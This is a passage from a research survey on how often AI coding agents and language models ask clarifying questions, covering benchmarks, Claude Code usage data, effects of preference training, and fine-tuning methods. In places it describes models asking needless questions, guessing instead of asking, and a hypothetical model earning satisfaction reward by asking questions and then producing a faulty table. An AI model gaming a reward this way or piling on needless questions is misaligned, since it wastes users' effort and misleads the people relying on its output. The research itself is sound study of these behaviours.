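| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

NullClaw has the highest average ask rate, at 26.6% against 8.5–10.7% for the other three programs. But switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw multiplied DeepSeek V4 Pro's ask rate by almost sixteen and nearly halved that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the other three programs, the choice of model makes more difference than the choice of program. Huang and colleagues don't establish what in NullClaw causes the extra questions.

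Agents in NullClaw asked questions 17.0 percentage points more often than agents in the other programs when tasks were unclear. They also asked 6.3 points more often when tasks were complete and questions were needless. Because the increase was about 11 points larger on unclear tasks, NullClaw made the models more selective about when to ask, as well as more likely to ask.

The setting probably lowered all the rates. The researchers ran Codex in its non-interactive mode with approvals switched off. No agent received a reply in any of the programs, and each run had a five-minute limit. A model that recognises an unattended run has good reason to carry on without asking. The Codex rates therefore don't show how often it would ask a person working with it in a terminal.

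An explicit tool for asking may have the opposite effect. With such a tool in LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked in most attempts at the office tasks and Gemini 3 Pro in fewer than a fifth. The pattern was reversed in HIL-BENCH, where the GPT models seemed reluctant to ask and Gemini asked freely. The two tests have no models in common, which may explain some of the difference. They also measure asking differently, since LHAW's ask rate includes any attempt with at least one question. GPT-5.4 averaged about two questions per coding task in HIL-BENCH, so it could have asked in most attempts and still left 73% of the gaps open.

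A model's success on fully specified tasks is also a poor predictor of how it handles incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models on AM-BENCH's complete tasks but ranked fourth and fifth on the unclear ones. Stopping to ask counted against every agent, but that does not explain their low ranks, since these two had the lowest ask rates. In HIL-BENCH, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored similarly on complete coding tasks, at 67.3% and 69.1%, but Opus asked two and a half times as many questions, by the estimate above.

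### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Records of real use are more favourable, at least for one product. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 18 February 2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

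That last comparison circulates in two versions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* repeats the one in Anthropic's main text, which compares complex tasks with simple ones. A post by CFA UK, a professional body for people who work in investment, compares Claude's questions with users' interruptions on the most complex tasks. Other sentences in that post match Anthropic's summary word for word, so the second version may also come from Anthropic, and both could be true. Only the first describes how Claude's behaviour changes with the difficulty of the work.

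Neither ratio gives the share of incomplete requests about which Claude asked. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping helps a little. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%), requesting credentials or access (12%) and getting approval for an action (11%). Only clarifying a vague or incomplete request plainly matches the benchmark cases. Offering a choice may also count as a clarifying question if the user has a preference that the agent can't infer, but it may be a courtesy if either approach would do. Depending on what counts, clarifying questions could make up from about an eighth of the stops to most of them.

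Claude itself classified the sessions and the reasons, and Anthropic says privacy constraints prevented it from checking the underlying data by hand. The company also has an interest in the result, since it says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks and recommends that other developers do the same. But it cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the numbers.

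Other evidence from real use suggests a lower rate. King and Flanigan cite a study of coding sessions by Baumann and colleagues (2026), in which agents sought clarification 1–2% of the time, while users corrected or rejected the agents' output 44% of the time. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users interrupted 5% of turns and more experienced users about 9%. If Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, its rate was several times the one Baumann and colleagues found. The studies may have covered different agents and counted questions differently, so it's unclear how much of this gap reflects the agents' behaviour.

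The product's hidden instructions could also affect how often an agent asks. Milco reports in *Proceed Without Asking* that Claude Code's system prompt (the instructions the product gives the model before the user types anything) included a statement that the user "cannot answer questions mid-task" and an instruction to carry out reversible actions without asking, even though Milco was at the keyboard. He found the passage in the program's files and believes that Claude Code adds it only under certain settings. This is one user's account, and it doesn't measure the passage's effect on Claude's behaviour. If it is right, though, two people using the same model in the same product could see quite different ask rates without knowing why.

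### Why the two kinds of evidence can both be right

The benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of requests that need a question than everyday use does. Every task in HIL-BENCH has at least three gaps, and the researchers discarded tasks that agents could pass by guessing. Claude Code's median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and much of that work was probably small, clear steps where a question would have been a nuisance. Incomplete requests are still common in software work. King and Flanigan cite an analysis of GitHub issues in which 76% were at least somewhat underspecified and 39% were too vague to tell what a successful solution would be. But people writing issues for colleagues may leave out more than people instructing an agent and watching the result.

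A Claude Code user can read the first lines of output, see that the agent has misunderstood and stop it, whereas a simulated user in HIL-BENCH only answers questions. When correction is that easy, acting first can be a reasonable choice. In an unattended run, the same misunderstanding might go uncorrected for hours. More experienced Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% among newer users, so they relied more on being able to interrupt.

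The most important difference between benchmarks and logs of real sessions is that only benchmarks list the questions the agent should have asked. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 complex tasks need a question, and an agent asks one in 60 of those 400. Out of 1,000 simple tasks, 100 need a question, and the agent asks one in 25 of those. The log would show the agent asking 2.4 times as often on complex tasks, which looks like good judgement, but it asked in only 15% of the complex tasks that needed a question, compared with 25% of the simple ones. Anthropic's finding is compatible with this pattern and equally compatible with the reverse, in which Claude asks in a larger share of the tasks that need a question as tasks get harder.

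The HIL-BENCH results for Claude Opus 4.6 fit the deployment data better than the pass rates alone suggest. By the estimate above, it asked more questions per coding task than any other model in the test, and only about a quarter of them were relevant to a planted gap. Such an agent would often stop to ask in everyday use but still fail to ask many of the questions that mattered. Anthropic's sessions probably involved a different mix of Claude models, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed.

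Some interruptions show where an agent should have asked a question. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Claude could have asked for some of that context beforehand, but a question would not have prevented ordinary coding mistakes. Counting interruptions probably underestimates the number of missed questions, because some users discover a wrong assumption only after the agent has finished.

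## What preference training does to asking

Agents can ask useful questions when a prompt or program leads them to, but they seldom do so by default. Part of the reason may be how developers collect preferences. A rater reads a conversation and compares two candidates for the next reply. For the quarterly table, one candidate is a finished table of calendar quarters and the other is "Calendar or fiscal?" The rater can't see the table that the question would have led to, so the finished table looks more helpful than a question that delays the work. Training then makes the model more likely to guess. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why models tend to presume one reading of an ambiguous request.

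Careful raters could produce the same bias. Suppose each rater imagines being the user. The 70% who have calendar quarters in mind prefer the table, because it is what they wanted, and the 30% who have fiscal quarters in mind prefer the question. Developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, so the pair goes into training as a win for the table. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several raters per pair. Leaving out pairs where every preference was slight, raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. About a fifth of the disagreements the researchers sampled involved an underspecified request. Reward models trained on this data favoured one reply about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed.

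Language models often rate replies in place of people, and they too tend to give questions low scores. In a test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues on underspecified requests, a language-model judge gave replies that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked for clarification 6.94. Covering several readings is often sensible, so this doesn't show that the judge would score a guess above a question. The researchers also found six underspecified requests in an existing benchmark where one of the competing models had asked a question instead of answering. The question lost in five of them, which is suggestive, but the sample is tiny. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a related bias in reward models. All those tested scored a direct wrong answer above a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty.

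### Measuring a model as it trains

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tried to find when in training models stop asking questions. In linguistics, grounding is what speakers do to make sure they understand each other. The researchers looked for three signs of it: requests for clarification, follow-up questions for more detail, and acknowledgements such as "I see".

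The researchers took 100 written conversations in which one person gave another emotional support. For each message from the supporter, a model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. GPT-4 labelled the replies, and the researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how often the model and the human used the same kind of grounding in the same place. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

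The model was Mistral 7B, a small open model. The researchers fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a collection of example conversations, and saved ten evenly spaced copies, or checkpoints, along the way. They then took the checkpoint that agreed best with the human supporters, trained it further with DPO on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, and saved ten more. They replayed the conversations with every checkpoint.

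Agreement showed no correlation with the amount of supervised fine-tuning. During DPO it fell as training went on, with a correlation of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications. The last figure is easy to misread as a fall in the number of clarifications. It describes whether the model clarified in the same places as people did. The frequencies tell a different story:

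| Share of supporter messages | Human | Mistral after fine-tuning | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarification request | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Clarification requests were slightly more common after DPO, though the difference is within the margin of error. The researchers cut each conversation to 22 messages, half of them from the supporter, so these percentages amount to roughly five requests before DPO and ten after it. A correlation based on where so few requests occurred is unreliable. The fall in follow-up questions may be better evidence that DPO reduces asking, although the margins of error for those questions also overlap. Many follow-ups, such as "Are you happy about the new position?", could change what the supporter says next, so they would count as clarifying questions under the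 definition used here.

Ten checkpoints is also a very small sample. Even if they were independent, a correlation of −0.78 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.95 to −0.30, and the true uncertainty is greater because each checkpoint continues from the one before. Starting DPO from the best-scoring checkpoint may have added to the decline, since part of that score was probably luck. A 7-billion-parameter model playing a supporter is very different from a current agent editing files.

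The same study does offer some support from other models. Shaikh and colleagues tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. The frequency of grounding, averaged over its three kinds, fell by 7.0% after PPO, a reinforcement-learning method common in RLHF, and by 12.1% after DPO. Agreement with people fell by 39.0% and 42.5%, respectively. These averages mix questions with acknowledgements, so they don't isolate the effect on asking.

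More direct evidence comes from the training data, where only 11.83% of UltraChat samples and 18.35% of UltraFeedback samples contained any question from the assistant. In UltraFeedback, questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. (The paper gives 18.35% for both the whole dataset and the rejected replies, so one of these may be an error.) Training on these pairs pushes a model slightly but consistently away from asking. However, the count includes every question mark, even in "Would you like another example?", and a reply with a question may have been rejected for some other reason.

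### Are newer models any different?

Later studies mostly measure finished models, so they can show whether questions are still rare but not which stage of training made them rare.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, examined logs of real conversations with chatbots. The chatbots clarified in 2% of their turns and the users in 6%, so the paper describes models as three times less likely to clarify than humans. But those humans were the chatbots' users. In a separate dataset where people played the assistant, they also clarified in 2% of turns. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a 2% rate isn't low in itself.

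Their benchmark, RIFTS, is more informative because it includes both requests that seem to need a clarifying question and requests that don't. It has 1,740 requests from the logs, sorted by whether a trained model predicted that the user would have to clarify, correct or follow up. The models tested responded suitably to 96% of the requests that needed no question and to 2% of the rest. GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, both scored 25.3% overall, below the 33% expected from random choice. The labels depend on the predictor, which was much better than chance only on the cases the researchers selected, so the exact scores are less reliable than the large gap between the two kinds of request.

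*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports an ask rate below 3% for Gemma3-27B before special training, and the same pattern for Qwen3.5-27B. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous query but still treat it as fully specified, and attributes this to current reward signals. Preference training would produce this result if it discouraged asking without removing the ability to detect missing information. Other causes, such as fine-tuning examples in which every request gets an answer, would produce it too.

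Some evidence points the other way. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small reasoning model, asked 354 questions, while the older Llama 2 13B asked 276. Llama 2 asked as many as 327 when prompted to reason step by step. These totals include irrelevant questions, and the models differ in much more than their preference training. Still, the results suggest that training or prompting a model to reason could offset some of the bias, although o3-mini showed no such benefit on RIFTS.

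### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

If raters undervalue questions because they can't see what follows, one remedy is to show them. Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this with short factual questions from AmbigQA and the larger dataset behind it, in which a question can have several acceptable answers. Their method creates a preference label in five steps:

1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
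2. For each clarifying question, a simulated user replies on behalf of each person who might have asked. There is one such person for each acceptable answer.
3. The model gives a final answer after each reply.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of these people who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer gets a score in the same way, without any further conversation.
5. The higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one for DPO. If there is a tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

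For the quarterly table, the method simulates one user who means calendar quarters and one who means fiscal quarters. A calendar table satisfies only one of them, so it scores 0.5. Asking which quarters the user means leads to the right table for both, so the question scores 1 and replaces the table as the preferred response.

Giving each reading one simulated user ignores how common each reading is. If 97% of real users meant calendar quarters, the scores would still be 0.5 for answering and 1 for asking, so training would still favour asking. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, that would be the wrong choice, because asking would score 0.95 with real users and assuming calendar quarters would score 0.97. Weighting the simulated users by how common their readings are would fix this if the developer knew the proportions and included the penalty in the training score. Without the penalty,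 asking would still score 1, against 0.97 for answering.

The main experiment compared ways of labelling the same candidate questions. The figures are F1 scores, which measure how well the model's answers match the answers that the different users expected:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
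| Always asks, then DPO with single-reply labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then DPO with future-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

A reward model trained on more than 3.8 million ordinary comparisons supplied the single-reply labels. These labels barely helped two of the three models, and the future-turn labels beat them by 4 to 6 points on all three. This is good evidence that seeing the outcome helps to pick better questions. It doesn't test whether ordinary labels suppress asking, because all the models in the last three rows had to ask every time.

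For Llama 2, asking with future-turn labels raised the score on unambiguous questions from 25.4 to 38.3, more than on ambiguous ones, where it rose from 16.8 to 28.2. This is puzzling because an unambiguous question leaves nothing for the user to clarify. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarification can help a model recover correct answers in general. Another likely explanation is that the simulated user, which knows the target answer, gives hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities.

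They also trained a version that could either ask or answer. Training on future-turn labels raised Llama 2's ask rate from 12% to 56% and its F1 score from 21.3 to 24.3. But its choice between asking and answering matched human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same ask rate. Given the test's mix of questions, this implies that it asked about roughly 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the unambiguous ones. A separate classifier trained to decide when to ask matched the human labels 59.0% of the time, yet led to a slightly lower F1 score of 23.9. The model may therefore have learned to ask when it could use the reply, which isn't always when people see ambiguity.

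### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

A direct answer ends the conversation in that method, so a user who gets the wrong table never has a chance to object. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, let the conversation continue after every kind of reply. To score a candidate reply, a simulated user with a hidden goal carries on the conversation for a few turns. The program repeats this several times, because the same reply can lead to different conversations, and takes the average score:

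reward for a reply = average over the simulated continuations of (task success + interactivity − length penalty)

The task success score compares the final product with a reference, for example by running tests on the code. A language-model judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on these rewards by imitating the best replies, by DPO on pairs of better and worse replies, or by reinforcement learning.

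One example illustrates the proposed effect of looking ahead. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, while the trained model first asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code with the unrequested steps. Task success alone gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no solution yet. When the reward included two or three further turns, the question scored much higher. A single case can't show how often this happens.

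On simulated coding tasks, the model trained with online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, passed 13.0% of tests. The original model passed 9.3%, or 11.0% with a prompt encouraging questions. On difficult mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the prompted one. The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance averages relative improvements over the better baseline, so the gain in percentage points is much smaller.

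The researchers also gave the model trained on coding a different task, answering questions about a passage, some of which were ambiguous. Its results give an ask rate and a false-ask rate:

| Model | Ask rate | False-ask rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 11.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% | 6.7 points |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% | 25.2 points |

The training more than tripled the original model's ask rate and nearly quadrupled its selectivity on a kind of task the model had not been trained on. It also made the model ask for clarification on more than a quarter of the clear questions.

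### Would users rather correct a quick answer?

Raters may have a good reason to prefer answers to clarifying questions. If users can easily correct a wrong table, preference training may have taught models what people want, and making them ask more would be a mistake.

Whether asking is better than guessing depends on how much trouble a correction causes the user. If a user who gets the wrong table loses d by having to notice the mistake, explain it and wait for a new table, guessing has an average value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − d) = 1 − 0.3d. Asking has a value of 1 − c, so it is better when c < 0.3d. With c = 0.05, asking is better only if d is more than about 0.17.

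| How the label is made | Calendar table | Question | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on single replies | 70% of raters | 30% of raters | Table |
| Final result, no corrections allowed | 0.70 | 0.95 | Question |
| Final result, a correction costs 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | Table |
| Final result, a correction costs 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | Question |

Scoring a response by its effect on later turns therefore doesn't always favour questions. A reward like CollabLLM's can favour a quick guess if the simulated user corrects it easily. But the method of Zhang, Knox and Choi treats every wrong guess as final, so it overstates the benefit of asking.

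Logs suggest that corrections often take users time and effort. According to Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, users corrected or restated their requests in about 23% of turns with chatbots, compared with 7% with human assistants. About 11% of the sessions they examined from returning users began with a correction or restatement of a request made within the previous half hour. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's message was a correction or restatement rose from 12% at the start to 30% after an earlier one. Early misunderstandings may not cause the later ones, since some requests are harder to satisfy than others, which would produce the same pattern.

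Wu and colleagues had 201 paid participants write a document with the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and participants spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. The prompted model was the slowest of the three, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user also complained of having to repeat information. People seem to accept questions that move the work forward but resent questions that don't.

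Two limitations of the study matter for this objection. Participants had to exchange at least eight turns with the assistant, so nobody could take a good first draft and leave. They also began with only a rough idea of what they wanted to write, and questions are more useful to such people than to someone who knows exactly which quarters the table should cover.

Satisfaction may also be a poor guide to whether a question helped. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) compared conversations with and without clarifying questions in an experiment with 180 people making everyday decisions. The researchers made some of the assistant's recommendations break a constraint the user had stated. People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, which counts against the idea that users dislike being asked. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted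 more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in the part of the decision that the questions had covered.

This complicates the remedy of letting raters see the whole conversation. If developers rewarded questions for raising satisfaction, a model could earn that reward by asking about the fiscal year and then building the wrong table, since the user might no longer check it. Comparing the final table with what the user wanted would catch the mistake. Zhang, Knox and Choi use only this kind of comparison, while CollabLLM adds a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was.

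## Fine-tuning on synthesized ambiguous instructions

A developer can also fine-tune a model directly on examples in which the right reply is a clarifying question. Existing conversation datasets such as UltraChat contain few of these examples, so developers make their own, usually by removing information from a complete task.

### From a complete task to a training example

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, do this with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers. In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. Eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 come to $64. The problem becomes training data in seven steps:

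1. A language model puts brackets around each fact that the answer depends on, such as the price, the discount and the number of glasses.
2. A program deletes one of these facts at random, in this case the price.
3. The model smooths the wording. The problem now says that every second glass costs 60% of the price and asks what Kylar must pay for 16.
4. The developer tells a model that the problem lacks key information and instructs it to ask for it. The model writes, "What is the price of the first glass?"
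5. A simulated user, which has the original problem, replies that the price is $5.
6. The model solves the problem. If it gets $64, the developer keeps the conversation, and otherwise discards it.
7. The developer adds complete problems to the training set, each with a direct solution as the right reply.

The hint in step 4 is necessary because a model that rarely asks would produce few questions to learn from. The training example omits the hint, so the fine-tuned model has to learn to ask without it. Step 7 is just as important because, without complete problems, a model could fit the training data perfectly by asking a question every time.

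A correct final answer doesn't prove that the clarifying question was needed, though. If someone deletes "Neil Armstrong" from a question about which country the first man on the moon came from, the question is still easy to answer. Developers can catch such cases by having a model attempt the altered task several times. For their test set, GSM-MC, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 attempt each altered problem 16 times with a simulated user available. They discarded a problem if the model solved it more than 12 times without asking a question, because the deleted fact was evidently not needed, or more than 12 times after asking one, because the gap was too obvious. They also discarded problems the model never solved. This left 1,368 problems. A harder set, GSM-MCE, adds irrelevant details and has 1,134 problems.

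The rule against obvious gaps removes problems such as "a box contains some red balls and 5 blue balls", where the word "some" shows that a number is missing. This makes the test harder but less like everyday requests, in which a vague word is often the reason to ask a question.

Running 16 attempts per problem was too expensive for the training data, so Wang and colleagues used a smaller model to generate conversations and kept the successful ones. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that can reason before replying, solved 44.2% of the GSM-MC problems after fine-tuning on this filtered data, compared with 27.2% after fine-tuning on an equally large unfiltered set.

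These results are from fine-tuning on the filtered data. The ask rate comes from GSM-MC and the false-ask rate from the original GSM8K test. Both Qwen models ran with reasoning mode on.

| Model | Ask rate | False-ask rate | Selectivity | Incomplete problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 points | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 0.7% | 69.9 points | 44.2% |
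| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4 points | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 86.8% | 30.9% | 55.8 points | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.8% | 0.1% | 57.7 points | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 75.2% | 0.3% | 74.9 points | 57.4% |

Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the models that had almost never asked clarifying questions. Afterward, Llama also asked questions on nearly a third of the complete problems, and the share of complete problems it solved fell from 64.1% to 48.6%. Much of that drop probably came from the needless questions, since the test scored only the first reply. Wang and colleagues conclude that their training preserves general ability, and most of their results support this, but Llama's drop does not.

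They also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct answer, a bonus for asking about an incomplete problem and a penalty for asking about a complete one. After fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B solved 74.0% of the incomplete problems and Llama's false-ask rate dropped to 12.6%. Qwen3-8B did better with reinforcement learning alone (85.5% against 83.1%). It had generated the fine-tuning conversations itself, so it had less to learn from them.

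### Deleting a fact does not always leave a gap

*Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025) measures how often a deletion makes a clarifying question useful. Its dataset, HotpotQA-FLM, uses trivia questions that require two or three facts from Wikipedia. Fact-level masking (FLM) deletes one of those facts. For example, answering when the composer of *Persian Surgery Dervishes* was born requires one fact that identifies the composer as Terry Riley and another that gives his date of birth. With the date deleted, the model should ask when Terry Riley was born.

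The reply comes from a second model, which picks one fact from a list containing the deleted fact, the other supporting facts and about 39 irrelevant ones on average. A third model, Flan-T5-Base, then answers the trivia question with the chosen fact added. The score for a clarifying question is the share of the lost performance that it restores:

recovery = (score with the reply − score without the fact) / (score with all the facts − score without the fact)

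For 400 items, one of the researchers wrote the clarifying questions by hand. Flan-T5 scored 53.0 with a fact missing, 68.8 with the replies to these questions and 71.7 with all the facts, so the replies recovered 84% of the lost score. Replies to GPT-4o's questions recovered 46%. GPT-4o sometimes asked for information it already had. In one item, the context included the fact that an official had served under Nixon, but GPT-4o asked which president he had served under instead of asking when Nixon was president.

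Only 27.6% of the 7,404 items in the full set could be improved by any available reply. In the rest, another fact might contain the same information, Flan-T5 might have memorised the answer, or the "supporting" fact might never have been needed. Toles and colleagues kept these items to avoid biasing their benchmark, but training on them would teach a model to ask questions whose answers don't help it.

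To generate training data, Llama 3 8B wrote questions for each item, with increasing randomness, until one retrieved the deleted fact or the model had made 40 attempts. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on 500 of its successful questions. Recovery on the full set rose from 26.9% to 37.2%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-4o. Merely repeating the trivia question recovered 22.5%, so these percentages overstate how well the models ask clarifying questions. The researchers suspect that the answering model favours facts that share words with the question.

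The choice of which questions to keep also affected what the model learned. On the 400 items, the fine-tuned model retrieved the deleted fact more often than GPT-4o (189 times against 145) but improved the final answer less often (72 times against 80). The training questions had been selected for retrieving the deleted fact, and sometimes another fact helps more. The researchers also tried selecting questions by whether the final answer improved, but found no significant gain.

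Every item in HotpotQA-FLM is missing a fact, and Toles and colleagues evaluate the quality of a model's questions but not whether it asks only when a question is needed.

### Starting from a vague task

*Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces IN3, a dataset built without deleting details from complete instructions. GPT-4 wrote short tasks in the style of human examples, such as "Locate the best yoga class in my city". It also suggested whether each task was vague, which details were missing, how important each was and what the user might answer. Human annotators then revised these suggestions. For the yoga task, they rated the city as essential and the criteria for "best" as less important. Of the 1,261 training tasks, 1,012 were vague, with an average of 3.6 missing details each.

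This avoids the traces that a deletion can leave, but there is no complete original or correct answer to check against, so annotators have to judge whether a question is worth asking.

Two copies of GPT-4 generated the conversations. One played the user, sometimes curt and sometimes talkative, and the other played the assistant, which could see the annotated list of gaps. The assistant first wrote out what was missing, then asked about one detail at a time, offered possible answers and finally summarised the completed task description. If the task was clear, it noted that nothing was missing. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on these conversations to produce Mistral-Interact, which is meant to talk to the user first and then pass the completed task description to an agent.

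The researchers recruited people to talk to the model about 108 test tasks, an advantage over the many studies that use another model as the user. Mistral-Interact asked about 72% of the essential details and 67% of the moderately important ones, compared with 68% and 57% for a Mistral model without this training. It raised an average of 1.3 details per turn instead of 2.8, which made each turn easier to answer but lengthened conversations from 1.6 rounds to 4.2.

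It also correctly judged whether a task was vague 85.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for GPT-4. But 95 of the 108 tasks were vague, so a program that always answered "vague" would have scored 88.0%. With only 13 clear tasks, the test provides very little evidence about how often a model asks needless questions. Huang and colleagues still used this accuracy measure in 2026, reporting 65.7% for the untrained Qwen3-4B and 73.1% for the same model with one of the methods they compared with their own. A method could raise this score just by making a model answer "vague" more often.

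Users judged 22.2% of an agent's subtasks unnecessary when it received ten of the tasks in vague form, and 1.9% when it received the same tasks in completed form. This suggests that clarifying a task before starting it may help, although the sample is small and users judged the agent's plan rather than its finished work.

### Examples that differ in one exchange

A model can learn a false cue from its training examples. If long conversations usually end with an answer and short ones with another question, it may learn to stop asking after a certain number of turns, whatever it has found out. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by pairing conversations that are identical except for the information that matters.

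In one of their settings, medical diagnosis, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and a separate model attempts a diagnosis after each reply. The researchers look for a single question and answer that raise the rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50%, and use the conversation up to that point as an example of when to stop asking. They then replace the last question and answer with a pair that leaves the rate below 30%, which gives an example of when to continue. GPT-4o writes a reason for each decision, and the model being trained learns to produce this reason before deciding.

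In the quarterly table example, one conversation would end with the user saying "fiscal", after which the model should build the table, and the other would end with the user naming a currency, after which the model should ask another question. Both conversations have the same length and tone, so the model can't use either feature to decide what to do. Liu and colleagues report that this training led to more efficient questioning and higher success than other fine-tuning methods, both in diagnosis and in mathematics, where the model decides when to stop reasoning.

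The four approaches differ most in how they establish that something is missing:

| Dataset or method | How the gap arises | What confirms it | Examples that need no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA-FLM | Deletes a supporting fact | Nothing; most deletions had no effect that a reply could repair | None |
| GSM-MC | Deletes a fact from a problem and rewords it | 16 attempts by a model | Complete problems, added in training |
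| IN3 | GPT-4 writes a vague task | Human annotators | 20% of training tasks |
| CaRT, diagnosis | Replaces the last question and answer | Diagnoses mostly fail | Half of each pair |

Action-based contrastive self-training, or ACT, puts the contrast in the replies instead. Chen, Sun and colleagues describe it in *Learning to Clarify* (2024). The training data label each turn of a conversation with the right action, either clarifying or answering, and pair a reply that takes this action with one that takes the other. The model then writes its own reply to the turn, and a classifier decides whether it asks or answers. Suppose the right action for the quarterly table is to clarify:

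- If the model builds a table immediately, its table becomes the rejected reply, and the question in the dataset remains the preferred one.
- If it asks about the currency, it has taken the right action, so a simulated user replies and the conversation continues. When the model then builds a table with the wrong quarters, the whole exchange becomes the rejected one.
- If it asks which quarters the user means and builds the right table, the exchange becomes the preferred one.

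ACT then trains the model on the pair with DPO. Because the dataset supplies a question whenever the model fails to write one, ACT can teach a model to ask even if it never does so on its own, which GRPO can't do. But ACT relies only on the label to determine whether asking was right. If an annotator marked a clear request as ambiguous, ACT would teach the model to ask about it even if the model's immediate answer was correct.

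### Imitating an oracle

The clearest success for plain imitation comes from Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*. They turned a dataset of shopping conversations into a guessing game. The model sees a conversation and a list of items the shopper could mean, with their brand, price, size, customer rating and position in the shop. It can name an item or ask about one attribute, up to three times. A scripted user always answers truthfully. A correct item earns 1, a wrong one −1, and each question costs 0.1, so the average reward is:

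reward = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × average number of questions

In one episode, the shopper asks, "How highly rated is that one?" when "that one" could mean any of seven garments. The best first question is which sizes are available. The answer, M, leaves two garments with the same brand, price and rating. Only their positions differ, so the model must then ask where the garment is.

The training examples come from an oracle, a program that knows the right item and always asks about the attribute that best divides the remaining candidates. Qwen2.5-7B learned to imitate the oracle's choice at every step. Few of the 11,035 real training episodes needed several questions, so the researchers made 18,600 more. They kept each real conversation but shortened its list of candidates and often changed which item was correct. They did not invent any text or delete facts from the request.

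The test had 2,483 real episodes, of which 1,701 needed no question. The untrained model asked in 51.9% of those but in only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones, so its selectivity was about −26 points, worse than asking at random. It scored 0.486, lower than the 0.584 it scored when told never to ask.

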